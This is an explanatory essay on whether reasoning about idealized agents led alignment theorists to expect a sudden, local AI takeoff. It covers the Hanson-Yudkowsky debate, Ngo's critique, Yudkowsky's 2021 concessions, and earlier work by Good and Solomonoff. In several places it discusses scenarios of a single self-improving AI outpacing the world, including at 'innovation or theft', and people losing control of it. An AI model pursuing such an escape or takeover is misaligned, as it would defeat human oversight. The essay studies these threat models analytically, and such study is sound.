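# Did reasoning about ideal agents lead people to expect a sudden AI takeoff?

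## What "takeoff", "discontinuity" and "idealized agent" mean

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI with far greater ability. The idea is older than AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, but the founders of that field coined many of the terms now used to discuss it. From about 2000 they reasoned about idealized agents, which are single programs with one clear goal that can choose well among all their options and rewrite their own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prolific of them, wrote for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many people in that circle also expected a sudden takeoff, in which AI would go from less than human to vastly more than human ability in one leap, with no very useful systems in between.

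People still disagree about whether reasoning about ideal agents produced the expectation of a sudden takeoff or justified it. The expectation still matters to planners. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) urge AI laboratories to track how much AI is speeding up AI research. They consider this speedup the most relevant early sign of rapid gains and possible discontinuities.

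### Abrupt, fast and local

LessWrong is the online forum where much of the debate took place. Its wiki entry *AI takeoff* defines a "hard takeoff" as an increase in capability that is fast, abrupt and local, all at once. A takeoff can have any one of those properties without the others. Suppose a score on which 100 is the ability of a skilled human professional, with one reading a month in two imaginary worlds:

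| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 46 | 55 | 71 | 100 | 150 | 240 | 410 | 730 | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Jump | 32 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 2,800 |

In both worlds, AI scores 2,800 in month ten, twenty-eight times the human score. In the smooth world, the score multiplies by about 1.2 in the first month, 1.3 in the next, and so on up to 2.0. This is fast, since AI goes from matching a professional to far surpassing one in six months. But someone who charted the first half of the curve and noticed that growth was picking up at a steady rate could have predicted the second half. People would also have had AI at 150, 240 and 410 in months five to seven to work with, worry about and regulate. In the other world, the score rises by two points a month to 48 in month nine, then jumps to 2,800 a month later, so nobody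 ever sees a system at 150.

That second world has a discontinuous takeoff, or jump, in which capability leaps well above its earlier trend with no useful intermediate systems. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-like breadth) measures the size of a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old pace. Chess programs, for example, jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. Someone has to decide how to extend the old trend, as AI Impacts admits, and that choice can largely determine the result. If the climb from 32 to 48 is treated as a straight line, the leap to 2,800 is worth about 115 years. If the same nine scores are treated as compound growth of 5 per cent a month, which fits them to within a point, the leap is worth just under seven years. AI Impacts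 considers discontinuities of more than about ten years rare, so whether this leap counts as one of them depends on how the trend is extended.

The same problem appears in real data. World output over the last ten thousand years fits a single accelerating curve, as the LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out, but the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay also uses "discontinuous" more broadly, to cover sudden changes in the rate of progress as well as in capability. A change in rate alone can still leave room for many useful systems of intermediate capability, so it is not a jump in the narrower sense.

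A fast takeoff is one that takes little time, whatever its shape. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. The smooth curve, at six months, is moderate on that scale but fast enough to be a hard takeoff under the LessWrong wiki's definition, which covers minutes to months. The research organization Forethought concedes in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that any threshold of speed is fairly arbitrary.

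The word "slow" has caused more confusion than any of these numbers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smooth progress, popularized "slow takeoff" with a definition based on the order in which economic growth speeds up, but people came to use the term for smooth progress in general. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the term because a smooth path may well lead to advanced AI sooner. On a smooth path, people use half-capable AI to help build better AI, so the gains start compounding early, whereas on a path with a jump, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

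A takeoff is local when one project or system outgrows the rest of the world combined, and global when the whole economy speeds up together. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the local takeoff idea, describes its typical case in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes. A small team, with resources that are tiny by global standards, finds one big innovation in the architecture of its AI. That quickly leads to several related innovations, and soon the AI is more effective than everyone else put together at key tasks of innovation or theft. "Foom" is slang for a sudden and local takeoff, but people have also used it more loosely. *New report*, the announcement of Yudkowsky's study *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), lists the choice between a "local" and a "global" foom among the study's topics.

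A takeoff can become local without being abrupt. Suppose a rival follows the smooth curve three months behind the leader. In month four the leader scores 100 and the rival 46, a ratio of about two to one. By month ten the scores are 2,800 and 410, nearly seven to one, though both have stayed on the curve throughout. A jump also doesn't have to be local, since a laboratory might publish its breakthrough the day it finds it.

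For safety work, whether AI progress is continuous can matter more than how fast it is. Some researchers hope to have weaker AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that this could work even in a very fast takeoff if each step in capability is small, but would probably fail if capability jumped, because the older system would be too weak to supervise the new one.

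### Recursive self-improvement and seed AI

The best-known mechanism for a sudden takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes it better at achieving the next. The statistician I. J. Good named the runaway version an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

Self-improvement is recursive when a system gets better at finding improvements. An optimizing compiler, a program that turns source code into efficient machine code, can compile its own source code to produce a faster compiler. Running the faster compiler on the same source brings no further gain, because it works faster but is no better at finding improvements. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses a scale with three levels. At the lowest level, a program merely alters its own code, as some computer viruses do. In weak self-improvement, a system gets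 better at its tasks within a fixed method of improvement, and the returns diminish. In strong self-improvement, the system improves the method itself. The paper classes virtually all of today's self-improving language models as weak.

Even strong self-improvement need not explode, since improvements may get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. Bostrom writes this as a fraction:

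rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points and each later one adds 0.8 times as much as the one before. The total gain then never passes 50. With a factor of 1.2 instead, twenty redesigns add nearly 1,900 points, and the total has no ceiling.

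Neither series contains a jump. AI Impacts likewise notes that each step of an intelligence explosion is only a little faster than the last, so the process is not strictly a discontinuity, although it could look much like one to people living through it. The feedback loop would produce a discontinuity only if the ability to self-improve appeared suddenly, so that improvement would die out in systems just below some threshold and accelerate in systems just above it. The feedback loop alone doesn't establish that threshold, so people who expect a jump need a separate argument for it.

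A seed AI is a small, well-understood program whose makers intend it to reach high intelligence by rewriting itself. Yudkowsky coined the term in 1998. The AI researcher François Chollet later described a seed AI as starting with problem-solving ability slightly above the human level and then designing better and better AIs. Yudkowsky replied in 2017 that this was more or less what he had meant, but that he would now ask more generally how a system's power grows with resources and further optimization. Chollet's description starts with an AI already past human level, so it does not cover how AI reaches that point or whether it gets there smoothly.

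The loop can also run without a seed, so no single program has to understand or rewrite itself. In Forethought's central example, a laboratory hands its research and engineering over to AI systems, which improve the algorithms used in the next AI systems.

### What makes an agent ideal

An idealized agent is a theoretical agent that pursues one goal, or one utility function, without the ordinary limits on computation, coherence or self-knowledge. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. The usual rule is that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), where a is an action and o an outcome.

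Imagine a program that runs a delivery van, with a utility equal to the number of parcels it delivers today. It has three options.

- The motorway: an 80 per cent chance of 100 parcels and a 20 per cent chance of a jam and only 20. Expected utility: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84.
- The back roads: 75 parcels for certain. Expected utility: 75.
- An hour spent rewriting its own route planner before setting out: a 90 per cent chance of 120 parcels, and a 10 per cent chance that the rewrite fails and the van delivers none. Expected utility: 0.9 × 120 = 108.

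So the program rewrites itself. Its makers did not have to make self-improvement one of its goals, because better planning lets it deliver more parcels. This reasoning connects ideal agents to recursive self-improvement, and it explains why people who thought about one so often ended up thinking about the other.

If the 120 were 90, the rewrite would be worth 81 and the van would take the motorway. The rule determines which option the agent chooses, but the size of the gain from a rewrite is an input to the rule and has to come from somewhere else.

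Real planners fall short of this ideal. They do not know the true probabilities, they overlook options, they need time to think, and they seldom understand their own code well enough to predict what a rewrite will do. Theorists leave out these limits to study what remains, as a physics teacher leaves out friction. One result is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power. Another is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues regard it as the strictest mathematical form of recursive self-improvement.

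### The broad and the narrow sense

Two rather different activities go under the heading of theorizing about idealized agents, and they began more than a decade apart.

In the broad sense, reasoning about idealized agents means informal reasoning, mostly in prose, about optimizers that modify themselves, which dates from about 2000. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is a good example. It is a near-book-length design for an AI that would benefit humans, and it starts from an explicit ideal, with a passage headed "Envisioning Perfection" that describes perfect software and then a perfect Friendly AI before discussing any trade-offs. Yudkowsky also thought AIs might vastly exceed the human level, and "very quickly by the standards of human timescales".

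His reasons for that include self-improvement, the option of adding more hardware, and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. The last two would apply even to a system with no goal of its own. He was also describing a possibility that a safe design must survive. He wrote that a safeguard that relies on the AI's limited intelligence may work very well for a while and then fail completely. These points require AI to advance very far fairly soon, but they don't require a jump in the strict sense.

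In the narrow sense, theorizing about idealized agents means MIRI's technical programme from about 2013, called agent foundations. Its researchers wanted theorems about questions such as how an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Much of this work concerned limited agents, because the researchers wanted a theory that would also cover real systems.

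Yudkowsky was writing about seed AI in 1998 and about very quick improvement in 2001, so the mathematics of 2013 cannot have been the source of the idea, though it may have strengthened it or protected it from criticism. We cannot tell from the dates alone whether informal reasoning about ideal agents led to the expectation of a sudden takeoff, because both appear in the same early documents by the same author.

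### Three questions in one

"Did reasoning about ideal agents lead people to expect a sudden takeoff?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may well differ.

The question can be read as a historical one about whether reasoning about ideal agents led people to expect a sudden takeoff. The evidence is then what people wrote at the time, the order they wrote it in, and the reasons they gave.

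The question can also be a logical one about whether the idealized-agent picture supports expecting a sudden takeoff, regardless of who expected one or why. The answer depends on whether premises about goals, utilities and self-modification imply a jump by themselves, or only with a further premise about how large and sudden the gains are.

The question can also be whether the idealized-agent picture kept people expecting a sudden takeoff after other evidence came in, especially evidence from AI systems that improved through ever larger training runs rather than by rewriting themselves. To test this, one could compare people who relied on agent models with people who did not, and see who changed their minds and when.

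The answers can differ for a single person. Someone might take the belief from Good, find years later that an agent model seems to explain it, and then hold on to it for longer than the evidence warrants. The agent model would then have helped the belief persist without having caused it, and whether the belief follows from the model would still be an open question.

Deciding what counts as "the agent picture" is complicated. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who traced the disagreement with Christiano to different ideas of what AGI will be like, with people at MIRI more inclined to think it will be novel and depend on new insights. That is a view about how researchers will discover AGI, and it is independent of whether someone thinks in terms of utility functions.

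Good wrote about the intelligence explosion in 1965. Yudkowsky wrote about seed AI in 1998 and published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Schmidhuber's paper on the Gödel machine followed in 2007. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and the book of the debate came out in 2013. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also came out in 2013, and MIRI's work on agent foundations dates from about the same year. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Christiano wrote about slow takeoff in 2018.

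## The view that reasoning from ideal agents led people to expect a jump

People who think reasoning about ideal agents led theorists to expect a jump usually point to what those theorists were used to thinking about. Someone who has spent years on the theory of ideal agents will probably imagine such an agent when asked how advanced AI will arrive. It then takes almost no further reasoning to expect a sudden takeoff, in which a single AI on ordinary computers becomes better than people at everything within days.

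The 2008 blog debate reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) is the best place to test this view, because Yudkowsky gave his reasons there at length and had to defend them. Yudkowsky, whose institute had once planned to build a seed AI, expected a local rise in capability lasting weeks or hours. By the end, an AI would be able to quickly produce inventions that would take humans decades.

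### How the picture could produce the expectation

Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff starts from a single agent, which can rewrite its own code far more easily than it can sell the rewrite to a program with a different design. Even two copies of the same program will form separate concepts of apples if each sees its first apple separately, and whatever each builds from its concept will be in terms the other doesn't share. So, he argued, a self-improving AI would keep its gains, use them to improve further, and pull ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the future he took Hanson to expect, in which many specialized AIs trade skills and the whole economy speeds up together. He doubted that specialized AIs could get that far, because he thought an AI that did biological research as people do would need a whole mind, which could learn other jobs too.

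He had some evidence for this, since programmers in 2008 could buy raw data for a new AI system but hardly ever bought what another system had learned. But the argument is about minds that improve themselves. It is much weaker if laboratories or whole research fields do the improving, because ideas also spread through papers and people who change jobs. Hanson listed information leaks and shared standards among the things that stop one competitor from getting far ahead in a new technology. He thought leaks were the main reason the winners in farming and industry had been less dominant than those at the origin of life.

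Access to its own source code lets an AI improve itself recursively. Yudkowsky imagined giving an AI the task of finding a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This would be an ordinary programming job, except that the AI stores its own memories with X. If it finds a better algorithm, it can install it in itself, and the improved AI moves on to the next task. People have never been able to redesign their own brains this way. Discovering Bayes's theorem did not make the discoverer's brain reason by it, and the brain's underlying workings have stayed the same through the centuries of science since.

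Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with bonds. Someone who owns a $100 bond that pays $10 a year and spends the payments will have received $300 after thirty years. Someone who uses each payment to buy more bonds at the same rate will own about $1,745 worth. The first process follows y = m · t, where y is the total return, t is time and m is the yearly payment. In the second, the rate of growth is proportional to the total so far, dy/dt = m · y, where m is now the rate of interest, so the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why he did not expect the future to continue past trends, though he did not believe that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like them.

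Compound interest grows smoothly, so he needed a further argument to predict a sudden jump. Human progress, as he described it, has several layers: evolution built brains, brains worked out methods such as science, and those methods produced knowledge and then machines. If machines start redesigning the brains that the later layers depend on, he argued, progress should either peter out or accelerate explosively. He compared it to a nuclear pile, where a tiny change in how many new neutrons each neutron leads to determines whether the reaction dies away or runs away. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

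The ideal agent matters because Yudkowsky's loop depends on the AI's "full understanding of its own source code". An ideal agent has that understanding by definition, whereas a real program might acquire it gradually, with its programmers doing most of the work in the early years.

The argument that one agent would improve suddenly in every domain depends on treating intelligence as a single quantity. Yudkowsky defined the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling a car's parts almost never produces anything that can travel, so a process that reliably produces cars is powerful. The definition covers choosing chess moves, designing vaccines and telling lies, and an AI that gets better at hitting small targets in general gets better at all of these at once.

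Hanson attacked this idea in his 2011 debate with Yudkowsky. He said that intelligence is like "betterness", a word for a vast range of things we care about. He gave the example of New York, which is a better city than most, but whose betterness is spread over thousands of details rather than contained in one part. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function. As evidence, he cited the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, though he called this evidence pretty weak. Hanson thought that clever people marrying each other, or some general feature of brain chemistry, could explain the correlation just as well.

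A cleanly designed mind also seems to need little hardware. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, about twenty million times faster. Yudkowsky suspected that much of the brain's parallelism only makes up for its slowness, and that the brain does not use the rest very efficiently. He guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human one could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

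The guess that desktop computers are already powerful enough for high-grade intelligence supports a jump in the strict sense more than any other step does. If it is right, only the program is missing, and high-grade thinking will run at computer speed as soon as someone writes it. Otherwise, progress has to wait for better chips, and the world gets weaker systems in the meantime. Yudkowsky wrote that getting AI right could in this way produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". He added that a successful AI might then spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

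Each step is supported by a text, and the steps reinforce each other. But Yudkowsky's scenarios as a whole fit this view less well. He expected that, by default, the AI that underwent an intelligence explosion would be built by researchers with shallow insight and would improve itself haphazardly. He hoped somebody would instead build the AI closest to the ideal, which would prove each change to itself safe before making it, and he thought the need for precision would slow it down. He also gave reasons for a sudden jump that don't involve agents, such as uneven difficulty in the search for better designs and the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He called his case a disjunction, meaning that its many separate reasons didn't all have to be true. The ideal agent can therefore be at most one source of his expectation, though it is the source of the parts about self-knowledge and efficiency,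 for which he had the least evidence.

### Hanson's complaint about untested abstractions

Hanson objected mainly to Yudkowsky's method. In June 2008 he said that his own forecasts rested on what social scientists had long understood about innovation, while Yudkowsky's rested on a new and untested theory. That theory explained history in terms of "optimization" and "recursion", and held that history speeds up most when the process that does the designing changes.

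Hanson then tried to test the theory. As he read it, the largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science, and the smallest with ordinary inventions. One list of the main events in the fossil record has five, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five belonged to the middle group, and none to the top group. The data on the human past are better. The arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar amount, but the theory seemed to predict that the first rise would be much larger than the others. Writing did appear at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Hanson admitted that the fossil record is poor and that he knew little about the first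 humans, so this was a weak test, though still more of a test than Yudkowsky had offered.

Hanson also used the modern example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computer tools could help people make better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 they showed an astonished audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users.

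Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. Engelbart's tools didn't change their users' brains, so he did not count the loop as recursive in the relevant sense. He said something similar about an optimizing compiler and about EURISKO, Doug Lenat's program that revised some of its own rules of thumb and then stopped making progress. He thought both were too weak to keep the loop going. He may have been right about all three, but if so, no past system had been recursive enough to count, and nobody could check the concept on a case where it was supposed to work.

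Hanson's post "Test Near, Apply Far" argues that we should test new abstractions on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. If an astronomer explains the great voids in space with a new kind of matter, we should ask where nearby we might find some. Inventing abstractions is "way too easy", he wrote, and the distant future is the worst place to try out new ones. He was also unconvinced by the claim that a self-improving AI must either fizzle or explode. A company could sort every possible model of demand for its product into a slow class and a fast class, then tell investors that the fast class makes the venture a bargain. Investors would be right to answer that very few companies ever grow that fast, however many of the possible models are in the fast class.

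One of Yudkowsky's answers was that Hanson's categories were no more neutral than his own. We can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because we know what the poison does to nerves and muscles. The second method works even for a case unlike any we have seen. Yudkowsky said that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one class because each speeds up growth came close to assuming the conclusion. In a later comment, which Hanson reprinted in *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own comparison.

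He also asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do it.

Yudkowsky's best answer was that several abstractions can fit past data and still give different forecasts. Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, might depend on the passage of time, rising investment, or how much thinking human engineers do. All three fit the record so far, but they give very different forecasts for a world in which the engineers themselves run on the latest chips. Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's own growth model for such a world made workers cheaper over time but never faster, and he asked how many new assumptions a model could take on before it too became unvetted. Hanson said that economists normally combine the number and speed of workers into one quantity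 of labour. Yudkowsky replied that nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Hanson then allowed that a model might reasonably treat speed separately.

These answers weaken Hanson's forecasts more than they weaken his objection. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt that models based on human workers would apply to much faster minds, but no comparable reason to trust "recursion" as a guide to what would happen instead. Together, their arguments supported wide uncertainty about growth once AI does the research, but Yudkowsky's forecast was much more definite.

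He did say what would count against his view. One such outcome was an AI that its programmers push to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond, and that keeps improving smoothly without an intelligence explosion. Hanson kept making the complaint, and in *Vet Abstractions* he calls it his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

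Hanson was criticizing informal prose, but in 2018, ten years later, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo raised a related doubt about MIRI's mathematical work on agents. He described a mindset he called "realism about rationality", in which people expect intelligence to turn out more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Biology makes little sense without the concept of fitness, but biologists can't write down an exact equation for it, as physicists can for momentum, because an animal's fitness depends on nearly everything about its body and surroundings.

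Ngo listed nine ideas that seem natural to people with this mindset, among them that there is an ideal decision theory and that AGI will very likely be an agent. None of the nine is about an intelligence explosion or the speed of takeoff. Anyone who cites him in support of the charge has to add that if intelligence has a short theory, a few discoveries might supply most of it, and AI might improve enormously when someone makes the last of them. Yudkowsky reasoned along these lines in 2008, when he wrote that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and architecture mostly a matter of deep insights.

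Ngo later preferred to describe the disagreement as being about how much we can learn about the AIs we are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. This version bears more directly on takeoff, because a theory of the limiting case doesn't describe how AIs become very capable, which is what the takeoff dispute is about. A theorist whose theory doesn't cover moderately capable systems can easily come to expect that there won't be any important ones.

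Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, thought Ngo had misread the programme. He said it had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to take that idea apart and fit it into the physical world. His main example was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematics, which an ideal reasoner would not need. Demski granted that the method still needs massive computing power, because the researchers start from the ideal and try to make it more realistic. Ngo doubted that this approach would get far if the ideal itself was incoherent.

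Demski's reply is a good defence of what agent foundations set out to do, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the older writing. He acknowledged that people at MIRI and elsewhere would nod along when he distinguished different kinds of optimization, then go back to talking as if there were only one, a habit Hanson had objected to in 2008. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that expecting a discontinuity can also lead people to want a theory in advance, because they expect fewer chances to learn from experiments.

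Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he argued that many separate AI services can speed up AI research without any self-modifying agent. For example, one system might propose designs for neural networks, another might write the training code, and a third might look for faults in the results. Engineers could use all three to build better versions of each, even though none of the systems reads its own code or has a goal beyond its own task.

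Yudkowsky had rejected something close to Drexler's model in 2008, when he argued against a population of specialists. If Drexler is right, "AI improves AI" never implied "an AI improves itself", and people inferred the second from the first because they already had an agent in mind. His model doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, though, since the services could still build on each other's improvements very quickly.

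### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2021

The most direct discussion of this criticism was a long written conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021. Ngo said that early writers on recursive self-improvement had relied too heavily on one very powerful abstraction, recursively applied optimization, and had given too little thought to how such abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. He thought Christiano had argued convincingly that AI would advance substantially before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

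Yudkowsky said that deep learning, including the game-playing program AlphaZero, had changed his mind about this a lot, but he did not remember Christiano doing so. He still rejected Ngo's diagnosis, saying that everyone knows the world is messy, and that knowing this is useless unless you can tell which way the messiness will push things. Ngo answered that it predictably pushes them away from the abstraction.

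Yudkowsky diagnosed his mistake as something close to what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, which says that people like to imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem but usually fail sooner, at some boring part. For example, a start-up worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then collapses because it can't hire enough programmers to write the app. In 2008 he had looked for the most powerful argument against Hanson's view that AI would not improve quickly, and had found self-improvement. He had missed a duller way for Hanson to be wrong, that developers could make progress on a problem by using 10,000 of Google's AI chips. Ngo remarked that this sounded more like an earlier success, but Yudkowsky meant that Hanson's arguments had failed early.

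On this account, Yudkowsky had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Self-improvement would have the effects he described, but something else happened first. Ngo objected that a forecast based on the argument also had to assume that nothing else would make the abstraction much less relevant, and that with this premise included, the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud.

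This is the largest concession in the exchange. It means the 2008 case, taken as a forecast of how AI would develop, depended on an unstated assumption that turned out to be false. He also conceded that he had focused on self-improvement because it was interesting and made a strong argument, which was most of Ngo's accusation.

Yudkowsky then partly retracted this, but the record doesn't support his retraction. He told Ngo that he had always presented self-improvement as a way for AI to go much further once it was capable, and never as the way it would reach human-level generality. But in 2008, the first scenario on his list began with a mind that was "dumber than the researchers" but fast. That mind improves itself to the level of a very smart human, and only then gains the insight that sets off the fastest part of the explosion. He called this the major nightmare scenario. He thought it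 less likely that programmers would bring an AI to average human ability with little help from the AI itself, which is the path his 2021 claim describes.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that he still expected a sufficiently smart AI to foom if people lost control of it, and that nothing about deep learning had falsified this. In a separate exchange about economic growth, he said he mainly expected growth of 5 per cent a year until everybody falls over dead within three seconds, without a period of 3,000 per cent growth first.

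Yudkowsky also did not accept that the theory of agents was to blame. Ngo had suggested that Yudkowsky's later arguments about consequentialism, the tendency of capable minds to choose actions for their results, might fail in the same way as the ones about self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that the two ideas were very different and had little in common except that both belonged to one coherent view of how minds work. He blamed his mistake on the audience of 2008, who took Hanson so seriously that he put his effort into answering Hanson and thought too little about how reality might depart from his own view in either direction. That may well explain why he argued so hard for a fast takeoff, but it doesn't explain why he chose a program that understands and rewrites itself as his strongest argument.

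## The view that the expectation came first and the agent theory second

The early alignment researchers can be defended on the grounds that the expectation of runaway AI came before their theory of ideal agents. I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion almost fifty years before MIRI's researchers set out to build a mathematical theory of such agents. On this view, people expected runaway AI for other reasons, and some of them later developed the theory because they wanted a self-improving AI to be safe. The defence works only if the early arguments did not depend on an ideal agent and MIRI took up the mathematics for the sake of safety.

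### Good's argument

The idea of a threshold beyond which machines build ever better machines is older than Good. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann was working out how a machine could build a copy of itself. According to passages that Zhang and colleagues quote, he thought machines could build others more complex than themselves only above a critical degree of complexity, and that the process can then become "explosive". Below that level, they could only build simpler ones. He never defined the threshold precisely, and he was writing about reproduction, not intelligence.

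Good applied the word to intelligence in a report about perceptrons, which were early artificial neural networks. Once a machine is good enough, wrote Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, people can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. The famous version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

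1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design one better than itself. The same goes for its successor, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

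Good left most of the fourth step unstated, but the philosopher David Chalmers spells it out in *The Singularity* (2010). The argument also depends on somebody building the first such machine, which Good thought would probably happen before 2000.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Good compares the machine with any one person, but a research community would presumably build it, and it would have to design better than all of them together to improve on their work. The improvements might also shrink with each generation and add up to only a modest gain. And the argument starts with a machine far above human level, so it leaves open whether AI reaches that level gradually or suddenly. Chalmers allows decades for AI to go from human level to smarter than any human, and decades more for it to reach superintelligence. Good's reasoning would still hold on that schedule, although Chalmers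 thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the second stage.

None of the steps requires an idealized agent. The machine could be a messy network of artificial neurons that designs a different network, with no utility function and no understanding of its own workings. In a passage from organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good guessed that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", even though computers would probably have a pulse rate about a million times the brain's. Yudkowsky, by contrast, later guessed that a cleanly designed mind could run on a desktop computer.

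An ideal agent could fill one gap in the argument. Chalmers expects the sequence of better machines only if each machine does what it is capable of, and he lists disinclination among the things that could stop it. An agent that maximizes a utility function has a reason to improve itself whenever the improvement would help it reach its goal. Good relied instead on people to put the machine to work. He wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and he thought their aims would decide whether the explosion led to utopia or extermination, but he didn't use those aims to argue that the explosion would happen.

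### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff complicates any argument based on dates alone, because he was a theorist of ideal reasoning who predicted an explosion well before MIRI existed. He had spent decades on the theory of ideal prediction from data, and Marcus Hutter later built AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, on his work. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) also expected progress to depend on a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take one to fifty years to develop.

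But his theory of prediction plays no part in the growth calculation. He treats AI systems as extra computer scientists and asks what happens as they become cheaper. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then:

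dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

The first equation gives the growth of the community as spending times what each dollar buys. In the second, the price of computing falls faster when more scientists are working on it. Solomonoff set A at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the price every four years, as he took the human one to be doing in 1985. Together the equations give:

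dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time. Solomonoff estimates that this takes about 4.6 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

He took the middle value for his own forecast. Hardware to match one human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so hardware for 10,000 artificial scientists would have cost $100 billion. After forty years of halving, it would cost about $100 million, and from then on people would spend a tenth of that, $10 million, each year.

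With R at 0.1, the community takes about 5.3 years to double. It reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, so the last tenfold increase takes about a year. But people would have lived with the doubled community for years by then, so this is a fast takeoff at the end of a smooth curve, not a jump in the strict sense.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations have broken down, and that past falls in the price of computing had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He had only faith, based on past performance, that more such technologies would be discovered. He instead expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

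In an afterthought he came closer to the idea of one dominant AI. Two scientists who work separately get about twice as much done as one, but the parts of one large machine can share everything they know in full detail, so he expected a machine's output to grow much faster than its size. This argument for concentrating intelligence in a single system depends on communication, not on the system's goals or its knowledge of its own code.

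### Vinge's runaway

Solomonoff's scientists multiply over a decade, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected a much more abrupt change. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters. He said he would be surprised if the triggering event came before 2005 or after 2030.

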